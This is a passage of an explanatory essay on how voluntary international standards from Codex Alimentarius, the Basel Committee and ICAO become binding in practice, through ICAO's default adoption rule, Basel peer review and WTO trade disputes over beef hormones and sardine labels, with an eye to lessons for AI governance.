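# How Voluntary International Standards Become Binding in Practice, and What AI Could Borrow

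## What "voluntary" and "binding" mean for the three bodies

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two United Nations agencies, sets international food standards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets the minimum capital that banks should hold. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the technical rules for international flight. A government may lawfully depart from any of these standards, and none of the three bodies can fine it for doing so. Most governments nevertheless base their own laws on these standards.

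Banking is the clearest example. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, whose members then came only from the Group of Ten industrial countries, published an accord on bank capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb a bank's losses. It called for capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. No treaty required any country to apply this ratio, but virtually every country with active international banks adopted it, according to the Committee's own history.

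People who want international rules for artificial intelligence have studied these bodies as possible models. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies on ICAO, the Basel Committee and others, ultimately focuses more on which functions AI governance needs than on which institution it should copy. The same approach suits compliance, because several separate mechanisms lead states to follow rules they could refuse, and an AI agreement might borrow one of them without copying the whole institution.

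### Four terms

A standard is an agreed written specification of how a product, a process or a regulator should perform. Examples include the 8% ratio and a limit on the amount of a preservative in canned fish. A standard becomes law only when a legislature or regulator writes it into national rules, or when a treaty gives it legal effect.

Soft law means international rules that states agree to but are not legally obliged to follow. A treaty obligation is a duty that a state accepts by joining a treaty. A state that fails to meet it has broken international law, whether or not anyone can punish the breach. One organisation can have both, as ICAO does.

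A standard is binding in practice when a state could lawfully ignore it but will rarely accept the consequences of doing so. A shipment of its shrimp might be rejected, a foreign regulator might refuse its bank a licence, or its airline might lose routes. "Binding in practice" is therefore a matter of degree and varies by state, since consequences that a small exporting country cannot bear may matter little to the United States.

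"Voluntary" refers mainly to the position of governments, not firms. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts*, Codex texts become enforceable only when a country translates them into its own legislation or regulations. Food companies in that country must then follow them like any other law.

### The three bodies

"Codex Alimentarius" is Latin for "food code". The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1961 and 1962, and it first met in 1963. Its texts range from general rules on hygiene, additives and labelling to specifications for single foods. The 2026 additions in the Commission's *Codex Texts* include baker's yeast, vanilla and large cardamom. The Commission's *About Codex* lists 189 members, made up of 188 countries and the European Union.

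A country that belongs to either FAO or WHO can join the Codex Alimentarius Commission simply by notifying one of the two agencies, according to the Commission's *Who we are*. This choice of agency has recently mattered for the United States. It completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January 2026, as HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced, and in July the Commission still named it a co-chair of a working group on new food sources.

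Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's Rules of Procedure (the edition FAO hosts, last amended in 2005), each member has one vote and a majority of the votes cast decides. The EU may vote in place of its member states, with as many votes as it has states present. Formal votes are rare, though. The only ballot reported from the July 2026 session in *Codex Alimentarius*, on the legal blog Tomorrow's Food and Feed, chose Spain over South Korea to host the committee on fish. The Commission approved new standards at that session with some members' reservations on record. The EU, for instance, entered a reservation about two mineral oils on a list of acceptable previous cargoes for ships that carry edible oil. By entering a reservation, a member tells the others that it may not follow the text, but the text can still enter the Codex.

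The Commission calls its texts "voluntary in nature". Its older Statutes had it publish standards "after acceptance by governments". Now a text enters the Codex once the Commission approves it, and each government then decides what to do with it.

The Basel Committee is smaller and much more selective. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten founded it at the end of 1974, after disturbances in currency and banking markets that included the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank. Its members are 45 central banks and supervisory agencies from 28 jurisdictions, according to its *Organisation and governance*. A jurisdiction is a state, or a bloc such as the EU, that makes and enforces its own rules, and the Committee also counts Hong Kong as one. The United States has four seats and China has two. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, has suspended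 the Russian central bank's access to its meetings and services.

When a country applies to join, the Basel Committee considers how much the country's banking sector matters to international financial stability, and as a result its members oversee over 90% of global banking assets (Das and Byres, 2024, *Basel Committee at 50*). The Committee decides by consensus, so no member can be outvoted, and it sends major decisions to a higher group of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement.

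Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions "do not have legal force". *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out that the Charter is not a treaty, and that the Committee is not an international organisation and has no legal personality. These limits fit the Committee's membership, since the officials who attend have authority to commit their own institutions, but a central bank cannot give away its parliament's powers.

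The same Charter nevertheless commits members to implement and apply the Committee's standards at home within a time limit, to treat them as minimum requirements, and to let other members review the result. A member that cannot copy a standard word for word into its law is to seek the closest equivalent. These commitments are fairly demanding, but they are soft law because no court will enforce them. Countries outside the Committee have made no such commitments.

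ICAO differs from both because it rests on a binding treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation (*The Chicago Convention*, 1944), which created it. ICAO now has 193 member states. All of them may attend the Assembly, which meets every three years and elects a Council of 36 states, according to ICAO. The Assembly chooses Council members for their importance in air transport, their contribution to air navigation facilities, or geographical spread, according to SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*. The Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, so 24 states can approve a standard for all 193.

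The Council issues Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), which cover matters such as pilots' licences, the airworthiness of aircraft and the layout of airports. According to ICAO, there are more than 12,000 SARPs in 19 annexes to the Convention, and a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to approval.

These rules are only partly voluntary. By joining the Convention, a state accepts a legal duty to work towards uniform rules and to tell ICAO when its own rules depart from a standard, but not a duty to apply every standard. A state that does not or cannot comply sends ICAO a formal notice, which aviation officials call "filing a difference", as Bentley (2026), of a firm that trains aviation staff, explains. Broadly, a state that departs from a standard breaks the treaty only if it fails to give notice. Recommended Practices are weaker still, because the Convention requires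 notice only for standards. ICAO describes the interpretation and implementation of its SARPs as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of each state.

The period in which each body was founded may partly explain why aviation got a treaty and banking a charter without legal force. In their foreword to the Microsoft collection, Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton write that formal treaty commitments were more likely to gain traction as the Second World War came to a close than they are today. If the period matters, an AI body founded in the 2020s would more probably resemble the Basel Committee. But the kind of problem each body was meant to solve seems to matter at least as much, since Codex dates from the early 1960s and its members also chose texts that governments could ignore.

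| Body | Members | Legal status of its standards | Main source of pressure to follow them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Alimentarius Commission | 188 countries and the EU | Voluntary; enforceable only through national law | World Trade Organization law, which uses Codex texts as its benchmark for food safety |
| Basel Committee | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | No legal force; members promise to implement them | Published reviews by other members, and conditions that large financial centres set for foreign banks |
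| ICAO | 193 states | A binding treaty stands behind them; a state may depart from a standard if it gives notice | Audits of states, and restrictions that other states place on airlines from countries with weak oversight |

### Joining, legislating and applying

A claim that a standard has near-universal "adoption" can mean that states have joined the body, that they have written the standard into law, or that regulators and firms apply it day to day. Figures for one of these are often mistaken for figures for another.

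Membership is the easiest measure to count, but it is the weakest evidence that a country applies a body's standards. Codex members are not obliged to apply any of its texts. Members of the Basel Committee do promise to implement its banking standards, but some have been slow. The final part of Basel III, the package of reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007–09, consists of eight revised standards. Turkey and India, both full members, had none of them completely in effect at the end of September 2025, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. Many countries without a seat on the Committee, meanwhile, have written its standards into their law.

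Most Basel Committee members have adopted Basel III, if "adopted" includes putting only key parts of it into force. The article on Turkey and India reported that only about a third of jurisdictions had fully implemented all the revised standards. Within days the Basel Committee (2025) reported that key parts of the same package were in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions (it now counts 27, apparently leaving out Russia). Both figures can be right, because the first counts only countries that have finished everything, while the second counts those that have put particular parts into force. In March 2026 the governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee gave a figure of about 75%, which includes jurisdictions "set to shortly implement" the rules, in a statement carried by MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation*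 (2026).

Application is the hardest of the three to observe. A state can pass a law that matches a standard word for word but employ too few inspectors to enforce it, a pattern known as paper compliance. Even honest application varies. During the financial crisis, investors and others lost faith in the capital ratios that banks reported. The Basel Committee's own analysis found worrying differences in how banks calculated the risk-weighted assets on which those ratios depend, so outsiders could not compare the ratios even though the banks worked under common rules. Through the *RCAP*, its programme for checking implementation, the Committee now separately monitors whether members write the standards into law on time, whether their rules are consistent with the text, and whether individual banks arrive at comparable results.

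The evidence is thinner for food. Codex surveys its members, and 131 of them, or 69%, answered for 2023, up from 52% the year before. Food Safety News' *Codex survey reveals feedback from members* (2024) reported that 83% of respondents were familiar with the general standard for food additives and 78% with the guidelines on nutrition labelling. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Use and impact of Codex standards* concludes from the same survey that the texts are a foundational reference for food law across regions. That is plausible, but the members were describing themselves, nearly a third did not reply, and a ministry can be familiar with a text without enforcing it. The survey supports the view that food regulators around the world start from Codex, but it doesn't measure how closely the food on sale conforms.

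### What the standards are for

How willingly a state follows a standard depends a good deal on what the standard does for it.

Most of the benefit of aviation standards comes from uniformity. Crews flying abroad need radio procedures, runway markings and navigation signals they already know, and pilots need licences that the country of arrival accepts. Few governments have any reason to invent their own system, which would mainly inconvenience their own airlines and the foreign ones they hope to attract. The difficulty is paying for the inspectors, engineers and accident investigators that the standards require, and a poor state may fall short without meaning to.

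Bank capital is different because a government can gain by being laxer than its neighbours. If two banks each have 8 million dollars of capital, one that faces an 8% ratio can hold 100 million dollars of ordinary loans, while one that faces a 4% ratio can hold 200 million. The second bank earns interest on more loans and can offer cheaper credit, but it fails sooner if the loans go bad, and the damage may spread to other countries. Each government therefore has some reason to want strict rules abroad and lenient ones at home. The Committee's members had this in mind in 1988, when they wanted to make the banking system more stable and end the "competitive inequality" caused by differing national requirements. A shared text does little to remove the temptation to be lenient, so Basel members also promise to examine one another.

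Codex has two purposes, to protect consumers' health and to ensure fair practices in the food trade. Exporters gain from both because, if most importing countries accept the same residue limit, one set of tests will serve for all of them. An importing country gains less. Its voters may want a stricter limit, and its farmers may welcome any rule that keeps foreign produce out. A sincere health measure can look identical to disguised protectionism, so somebody has to tell them apart, and Codex has no power to do so.

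Four mechanisms have developed around these incentives. Under adoption by default, used in aviation, a new standard applies to every member that does not object. Under reference in trade law, a separate treaty uses the standard as its benchmark, so a country whose food rules go beyond Codex may have to justify them with scientific evidence. In graded review, outside officials assess a state's rules and supervision and publish the results for regulators, investors and rival governments. Market access conditions let foreign firms in only if their home jurisdiction meets the standard, so banks and airlines suffer if their government ignores it, and they can lobby that government to change course.

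## Aviation: a standard applies unless a state objects

States that join ICAO agree in advance to a procedure under which later standards apply to them without a new signature, unless they object. Three short articles of the 1944 *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (the Chicago Convention) set out this procedure.

Article 37 requires member states to work towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their rules, and directs ICAO to adopt the standards that make this possible. The word "practicable" allows for states that cannot meet a standard.

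Under Article 90, once two-thirds of the Council have voted for a standard, the Council sends it to every member. The standard takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council chooses one, unless a majority of all members register disapproval first. ICAO now has 193 members, so 97 would have to disapprove to block a standard. A government that does not reply is not counted as disapproving.

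A standard therefore binds even a government that disapproves of it, except where that government files a difference under Article 38. The government must file immediately but needs nobody's permission, and the Council then informs all the other members. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (2025), a letter to member governments, describes the result as "conditional binding force".

### Why the work falls on the state that departs

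Changing the Convention itself is much harder. Under Article 94, an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the members, now 129 states. It binds only the states that ratify it, whereas a government that does nothing about a technical standard is treated as having accepted it. ICAO's 2000 edition of the treaty, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, lists an amendment enlarging the Council from 33 to 36 seats that had still not entered into force, although the Assembly had held at least four more sessions since adopting it.

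ICAO also asks a state that wants to depart from a standard to identify the exact paragraph, describe the difference, give its reasons and say when it intends to comply, while a state with no differences fills in one line of a form.

A state whose requirements fall below the standards faces a more serious consequence when its aircraft and crews fly abroad. Under Article 33, each member must recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that other members issue, provided the requirements behind them are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. A pilot with a Kenyan licence can therefore fly a Kenyan aircraft to Japan without sitting a Japanese examination. If Kenya's requirements fell below the minimum, Japan would no longer have to recognise the licence. Under Articles 39 and 40, aircraft and licences that fall short must carry a written list of their shortcomings and may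 not be used on international flights without permission from each state they enter. The United States and the EU apply much the same logic when they restrict foreign airlines.

States cannot opt out of ICAO's rules on how aircraft fly and manoeuvre over the high seas. Within its own territory a state may keep its own rules, although Article 12 obliges it to keep them as close to ICAO's as possible. Over the high seas, the article says the rules in force "shall be those established under this Convention". No state is sovereign there, so no state has local rules to preserve by filing a difference, and two aircraft meeting in mid-ocean need to know in advance which of them gives way. In effect, 24 governments on the Council can make law for civil flight over the oceans, and it applies to the aircraft of states that voted against it.

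Governments may have found this easier to accept because Article 3 excludes their military, customs and police aircraft, for which they promise only "due regard" for the safety of civil flights.

### One amendment from proposal to effect

Amendment 44 to Annex 15, which covers the information that states publish for flight crews, is a routine example. The annex had required states to issue a NOTAM, a short official notice to pilots, about space weather (solar activity that can disturb radio and navigation signals). Crews also receive separate space weather advisories. ICAO's meteorology experts recommended changes to the whole service, and the Council dropped the NOTAM requirement to avoid confusion.

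| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2022 | ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, its technical body, reviews the proposal |
| 26 January 2023 | ICAO sends the draft to states for comment |
| 13 June 2024 | The Commission begins its final review, with replies from 74 states |
| 2 April 2025 | The Council adopts the amendment |
| 4 August 2025 | Last day for disapproval; the amendment takes effect unless a majority object |
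| 27 October 2025 | Deadline for states to notify differences |
| 27 November 2025 | States are to apply the amendment |

The process took three years from first review to application, a year longer than ICAO says is typical. Most governments did not comment on the draft. If all 74 that replied had opposed the final text, they would have been 23 short of the majority needed to stop it.

ICAO was also less strict about notice than the treaty. Article 38 gives a state sixty days from the adoption of an amendment to report that it will not change its own rules, or to say what it proposes to do. ICAO allowed almost seven months, and asked about the differences that would exist on the day the amendment began to apply. That seems sensible, since few governments can rewrite a regulation in sixty days.

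The amendment cost states nothing, and ICAO expected it to save them a little because they would have one fewer notice to issue. The amendment shows how little a government has to do to accept a standard, but not whether a government would accept an expensive one in the same way.

### A difference that Europe notified

EU aviation law applies in every member state, so when it departs from an ICAO standard, all the members have the same difference to report, and they first agree a joint position. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) describes one such case. In March 2024 the ICAO Council changed several standards in Annex 4, on aeronautical charts, and Annex 15, with effect from 28 November 2024. The EU expected to change its law by then, but the work at its aviation safety agency, EASA, ran late. The Commission raised the problem with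 member states a few weeks before the deadline, and they agreed to notify the differences three weeks after it passed. The differences were to last only until the new EU rules applied.

Notices of this kind are common. According to the European Commission's lists, EU law differed from ten of the 13 annex amendments that went to the ICAO Council in March 2024. A difference may concern a single paragraph, and it does not necessarily mean a lower level of safety. ICAO sorts differences into three categories: national rules that are stricter than the standard, rules that reach the same objective by other means, and rules that are less protective or missing. It asks for particular attention to stricter rules that affect foreign aircraft, because visiting crews would not otherwise expect them.

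The EU's experience also shows that objecting takes organisation. ICAO sometimes issues the final text only ten working days before the Council votes, but the EU needs two to three months to settle its position. European representatives have had to ask the Council's president to postpone a vote, which the Commission calls extremely rare.

It is unsettled whether states must notify ICAO of differences from Recommended Practices. When ICAO audited EASA in early 2025, it recorded non-compliance because these differences had not been notified. Yet that April, ICAO repeated in a letter to governments that the Convention does not require such notice, although the Assembly has urged states to give it. EU governments had also taken the view that notice was not required, and removed Recommended Practices from their November 2024 notification. The Commission wants the EU procedure to cover them in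 future.

### Departures that nobody reports

A government that ignores ICAO's letters also ends up bound by a standard it has neither applied nor disclaimed. Even for the space weather amendment, ICAO lists several tasks for each state, including drafting a national rule, adopting it and training staff. A state still has to do these when a standard binds it by default. Changing the law is not enough either, because ICAO's guidance counts inspectors, equipment and enforcement as part of compliance. A state that complies only on paper therefore still differs from the standard and should report the difference.

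Many states have no reliable way to identify their differences from ICAO standards and notify ICAO of them. According to ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019), audits had found that more than 70% of states lacked an effective system for this, a finding that dates from about 2013. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, just over 60% of audited states have such a system. This is a large improvement, though the report describes the latest gain as slight. 80% of states still have difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the national manual that foreign operators consult.

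These figures measure whether a state has a system for finding and reporting its differences, not how many differences go unfiled. A state with a good system may still leave some out. It is reasonable to infer that many go unreported, but not to estimate how many. In its letter of April 2025, ICAO says only that the timeliness of notices is "not entirely satisfactory".

The main cause seems to be lack of capacity. To file a difference, officials have to understand the ICAO text, know what their own inspectors do in practice and compare the two, for every SARP that applies to them. ICAO's auditors blame shortages of qualified staff and the complexity of the provisions. Richer states find it hard too. In July 2025 officials from 15 European states attended a workshop on the practical problems of filing differences from a single annex, according to ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience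 to strengthen implementation* (2025). ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found that the regular budget provided no money to maintain the online filing system.

A state short of staff often finds it easiest neither to comply with a standard nor to give notice. The Convention's remedies are weak. The Council must report infractions to the other members, a state with a grievance can bring a dispute before the Council, and the Assembly must suspend the votes of a state found in default, but there are no fines. Unannounced departures are also the most dangerous kind, because foreign crews will assume that the standard applies.

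Recent proposals would do little about governments that never report that their own rules differ from the standards. In October 2026 ICAO described countries' enforcement of flight rules under Article 12 as "inconsistent", according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*. Its Legal Committee proposed the first guidance document on applying the article and a communication platform for countries to notify each other of possible violations. It also wanted to clarify that states can meet their duty through administrative penalties, civil actions or education, as well as criminal prosecution. These proposals, which the ICAO Council has yet to review, would help states deal with pilots and operators who break the rules. The same month IATA, the airlines' trade association, called for states to apply global standards more consistently, including those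 on accident reporting. ICAO's director of legal affairs had warned in September that geopolitical tensions were increasingly distracting its governing bodies.

### Which standards the default can carry alone

How much unreported departures matter depends on what states gain from them. In an invented example, adopting a common radio code costs each of two neighbouring states 1 unit, and each receives a benefit of 5 units if both adopt it. A state that expects its neighbour to adopt the code gains a net 4 units by adopting it too, and nothing by staying out. Its only risk is losing 1 unit if the neighbour does not follow, and an agreed text with a fixed starting date removes most of that risk. Once others follow a coordination standard like this one, a state has no reason to cheat.

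Now suppose that properly inspecting its airlines costs each state 3 and produces safety benefits worth 2 to its own people and 4 to its neighbour's. If both inspect, each comes out 3 ahead. But whatever its neighbour does, either state can save 3 by dropping its inspections and lose only 2. A starting date does not remove that incentive. The neighbour may also not notice the lapse until there is an accident, whereas a wrong radio code shows up on the first flight. A state can fail to meet a costly standard like this one because it is tempted to save the money or because it never had the money.

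The accident investigation standard seems burdensome. Under Annex 13, a state is expected to publish a final report after an accident, which takes specialists and money and may lead to criticism of the state's own airline or regulator. In *Publication of Final Accident Investigation Reports* (2025), a paper submitted to the ICAO Assembly, ACVFFI, an international federation of victims' families, complained of long delays and of reports that never appeared. The federation is an interested party, but ICAO's audit results are consistent with its complaint. At the end of 2024, states answered an average of 56% of audit questions on accident investigation satisfactorily, the lowest score of the eight areas audited, against 68% overall (ICAO, 2025). Continuing supervision is also weak. ICAO found that 45% of states had not finished setting up a programme to check their airlines.

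These audits examine oversight systems, which are expensive almost by definition, so they don't show directly how compliance differs for standards on charts or radio codes. They also don't distinguish states that would not pay from states that could not, although ICAO's emphasis on staff and funding suggests that many could not. Many standards also combine shared benefits with costs. A common pilot's licence lets crews work across borders, which every state wants, but it is only worth recognising if somebody pays for honest examinations.

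The default rule is probably enough on its own for coordination standards. Late adoption, as in the EU's charts case, is a nuisance that can be managed with a notice. There is still demand for new coordination standards. Thome (2026) reports in *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* that the Legal Committee backed further work on how the Convention applies to aircraft without a pilot on board, to avoid fragmented national rules.

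The default rule helps with costly standards but is not enough to secure compliance. It quickly produces an agreed minimum, and a government that falls below that minimum is in breach unless it reports the shortfall. But the rule provides no money for inspectors and no way to detect that they are missing. ICAO began its universal safety audits only in 1999, more than fifty years after governments signed the Convention. A state's reasons to comply with costly standards have to come largely from auditors who check and from foreign governments that can turn its airlines away.

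## Food: how trade law gave the Codex force

An ICAO standard applies to a government by default, but until 1995 a Codex standard took effect in a country only if its government accepted it, and few did. By 1993 about 10% of members had notified acceptances under a revised procedure for pesticide limits, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of that year's session.

Trade law changed this when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work on 1 January 1995. Every country that joined accepted its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement. The agreement covers rules that protect people, animals or plants from hazards such as toxins, drug residues and pests, if those rules may affect international trade. An annex names the Codex Alimentarius Commission as the source of international standards on food additives, pesticide and veterinary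 drug residues, contaminants, testing methods and hygiene.

The Codex texts stayed voluntary, but an exporting country could now challenge another country's stricter food rules before a WTO panel, a small group of experts appointed to hear one dispute. If the other country lost and kept its rules, the exporting country could get permission to raise tariffs on goods from the losing country.

### Three ways to set a limit

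Article 2 of the SPS Agreement gives every WTO member the right to protect health, provided its measures rest on sufficient scientific evidence and are not disguised protection for local producers. Article 3 gives members three options where an international standard exists.

Under Article 3.1, members "shall base" their measures on the international standard. Under Article 3.2, a panel presumes that a measure conforming to the standard complies with trade law unless the complaining country shows otherwise. Under Article 3.3, a country may choose a higher level of protection than the standard offers if it has a scientific justification or has set that level in the way Article 5 prescribes. Article 5 mainly requires a risk assessment, which for food means evaluating the potential for harm to health from an additive, contaminant, toxin or disease-causing organism.

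Article 3.3 seems to offer a country two ways to justify a stricter rule, one of which does not mention a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body, the standing tribunal that hears appeals from panels, decided in 1998 that both require one. It admitted that the distinction between them might therefore be "more apparent than real".

In a hypothetical example, the Codex limit for a veterinary drug in beef is 10 micrograms per kilogram, and three importing countries set limits of 10, 8 and 0.1. An exporter whose beef contains 9 micrograms per kilogram can sell to the first country but not to the other two.

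| National limit | Route | Legal position | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, equal to Codex | Conforms to the standard (Article 3.2) | Presumption of consistency | The exporting country must overcome the presumption |
| 8, near Codex | Based on the standard (Article 3.1), if a panel agrees | No presumption, but no penalty either | The exporting country must first make a case; the importing country must then answer it |
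| 0.1, far below Codex | Higher protection (Article 3.3) | Lawful if a risk assessment supports it | The exporting country must first make a case that no assessment supports the limit; the importing country must then answer it |

To make a prima facie case, the exporting country needs enough evidence and argument to win if the other side has no effective reply.

It is unclear whether the limit of 8 counts as based on the Codex standard. The country may have kept the Codex sampling method and the safe daily intake calculated by the Codex's scientific advisers, and lowered the limit only because its people eat more beef. The Appellate Body accepts that a measure can be based on a standard while adopting only some of its elements. It rejected a panel's view that such a measure must give the same level of protection as the standard, but it left the exact test "for another day and another case".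 The country would therefore be wise to have a risk assessment ready, either its own or one by an international organisation or another government.

The importing country needs a study that reasonably supports a limit as low as 0.1. The exporting country has to make its case first, but Article 5.8 entitles it to ask for the reasons behind the limit, and the importing country must give them. If the reply contains no relevant study, the exporting country already has most of what it needs to make its case.

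A fourth country might set a limit of 50. Article 3.1 formally applies to it too, but no exporter has a reason to complain about a limit that lets in more of its beef. The SPS Agreement thus pushes strict countries towards the Codex but has little effect on lax ones. Lax countries feel pressure mainly when stricter importers reject their food.

### Beef hormones: the ban that survived a defeat

The agreement's hardest test came almost at once, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef. In the 1980s the EU (called the European Communities in the legal papers) had banned growth-promoting hormones in cattle and refused meat from treated animals. Farmers in the United States and Canada used the hormones widely.

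In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered residue limits for five growth hormones. European governments wanted to wait for an EU scientific conference planned for later that year. According to the Commission's report of the session, Spain, on behalf of the EU states, moved to adjourn the debate and lost by 28 votes to 31, with five abstentions. The United States asked for a secret ballot on the limits, and the Commission adopted them by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

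The EU's observer protested that the decision cast doubt on the value of Codex standards, and warned that the EU might rethink its participation. Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland distanced themselves from that warning, and the United Kingdom distanced itself from the whole statement. In October a British minister told parliament that Codex limits did not bind members and that the hormone ban also applied to imports (Hansard, 1995).

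The United States and Canada took the ban to the WTO in 1996, and a single panel heard the two cases. It ruled that the EU had broken the SPS Agreement because the ban was not based on the Codex limits, because no risk assessment supported it, and because the EU protected consumers inconsistently from comparable risks. The EU appealed, and in January 1998 the Appellate Body upheld the finding on risk assessment but overturned the other two.

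The Appellate Body's reading of "based on" matters most for the status of the Codex. The panel had treated "based on" and "conform to" as the same, so any country with a different level of protection was in breach unless it could justify itself. The Appellate Body disagreed because the treaty used the two phrases in different places, apparently on purpose. It added that the panel's reading would make Codex recommendations binding, and that it could not lightly assume sovereign states had agreed to this.

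The panel had also put the burden of proof on the EU, reasoning that because the law presumes a conforming measure to be valid, a country that departs from the standard must prove its own measure valid. The Appellate Body called part of this reasoning a non sequitur. It held that the presumption might be an incentive to conform, but that choosing not to conform did not place a special burden of proof on a country.

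The Appellate Body was also lenient about what counts as a risk assessment. A government need not show that a risk reaches any minimum size, and it may rely on respected scientists who hold a minority view. It may also consider risks that arise because farmers misuse a drug or inspectors fail to catch the misuse. The measure need only have a "rational relationship" to the risk assessment.

The EU failed even this test. The studies it submitted on these hormones as growth promoters found them safe when farmers followed good veterinary practice. These included 1988 and 1989 reports by JECFA, the scientific committee that advises the Codex. Other material, including monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, showed a general risk of cancer from hormones but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. The EU also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones, but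 it submitted no assessment of that risk.

One scientist who advised the panel, George Lucier, did estimate that of about 110,000 breast cancers in every million women, one would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogens as prescribed. The Appellate Body noted that, if this was realistic, up to 371 people in the EU could get cancer. It still held that his single opinion could not outweigh the research that had examined residues, because he had not based that opinion on his own studies of them.

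The Codex limits therefore played a smaller part in the EU's defeat than one might expect. The Codex had no limit for a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, but the EU lost on that one too, because the EU had no risk assessment for that hormone either. For the other five, the scientific work behind the limits hurt the EU's case more than the limits did.

The European Commission welcomed the ruling as a victory for consumers, according to *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. This overstated the result, since the EU still had to change its ban or justify it, but the ruling did confirm that countries may choose more protection than the Codex offers.

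The EU did neither by its deadline of 13 May 1999. The United States then asked to suspend trade concessions worth $202 million a year, while the EU estimated the harm from its ban at no more than $53.3 million, according to the WTO arbitrators' report. The arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. In the parallel case, Canada asked for C$75 million and the EU conceded about C$3.5 million at most, according to the WTO report on that claim. Canada was allowed C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's case page, *WT/DS48*.

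The WTO authorised retaliation on 26 July 1999, and the United States imposed 100% duties on EU goods with an annual trade value of $116.8 million (*Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a case summary by the US trade representative's office). The sanctions hit products from Roquefort cheese to mustard (*WTO says beef hormone ban still unfounded*, in the farm newspaper Manitoba Co-operator, 2008). The EU paid no fine, but its exporters lost sales, and most of them had nothing to do with beef.

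The American sanctions cost the EU as a whole little, since they covered trade worth about 31 cents a year for each of its 371 million residents. Lifting the ban would have meant facing voters who did not want the meat.

In 2003 the EU revised the ban, making it permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five. Article 5.7, which the EU had not invoked in the original case, allows provisional measures where the scientific evidence is insufficient. The EU then challenged the continuing sanctions. In 2008 the Appellate Body left both the ban and the sanctions in place, according to *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, a note from the American Society of International Law.

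The two sides negotiated instead. Under a memorandum of May 2009, the EU let in more duty-free beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States kept its extra duties on a shorter list of products and could suspend them after three years. American ranchers who met the EU's rules gained sales, and the EU kept its ban.

### Sardines: the label that changed

A case about tinned fish went further towards giving the Codex force. It arose under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement). This agreement covers product rules outside the SPS Agreement, such as those on names, labels and quality grades, so it might apply to AI products. Its Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their regulations, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective.

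An EU regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exported a different species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex standard reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European species but let sellers use it for 20 others with a qualifier, such as the name of a country or region. According to *Part I. Standards And Related Texts Adopted at Step 8*, the Codex Alimentarius Commission had approved a revision of this standard at the same 1995 session as the hormone limits. The revision caused far less argument than the limits did.

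When Peru complained, the EU argued that its regulation predated the WTO and that the TBT Agreement's duty covered only new rules. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this in 2002, as it had rejected a similar argument in the hormones case. The EU also argued that only standards adopted by consensus counted, but the Appellate Body pointed to a note in the TBT Agreement that expressly includes documents "not based on consensus". A government that loses a Codex vote therefore cannot use the lack of consensus to escape the standard's legal effect.

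Finally, the EU argued that it had used the part of the standard that reserves the plain name for *Sardina pilchardus*, and that its regulation did not deal with other fish. The Appellate Body compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 does not concern people under 16. A government must take account of every relevant part of a standard, and a regulation cannot have a standard as its basis if the two contradict each other. The EU regulation contradicted the Codex standard because it prohibited the names that the standard allowed.

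Peru had to show that the Codex standard would serve the EU's own aims of informing consumers, protecting them and keeping competition fair. The panel had put this burden on the EU. The Appellate Body corrected that, relying on its hormones ruling, where it had corrected the same mistake. But it agreed that Peru had met the burden. The evidence did not establish that consumers in most EU countries had always taken "sardines" to mean only the European species, and a label naming another place or species would tell them what they were buying.

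In 2003 the EU changed its regulation to let sellers use "sardines" together with the scientific name of another species. It complied even though it had far more economic power than Peru. In the same year, it revised its hormone ban in order to keep the ban in place. The legal obligation was similar in both cases, but the EU could easily give way over a label because few European voters cared what Peruvian fish was called.

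### What legal force did to the Codex

Governments began to treat the wording of Codex texts as a legal matter. At the 1995 session, France entered a reservation on grain standards because their optional provisions might become a reference at the WTO. Commission members complained that the session was too short for the long debates the new trade rules required.

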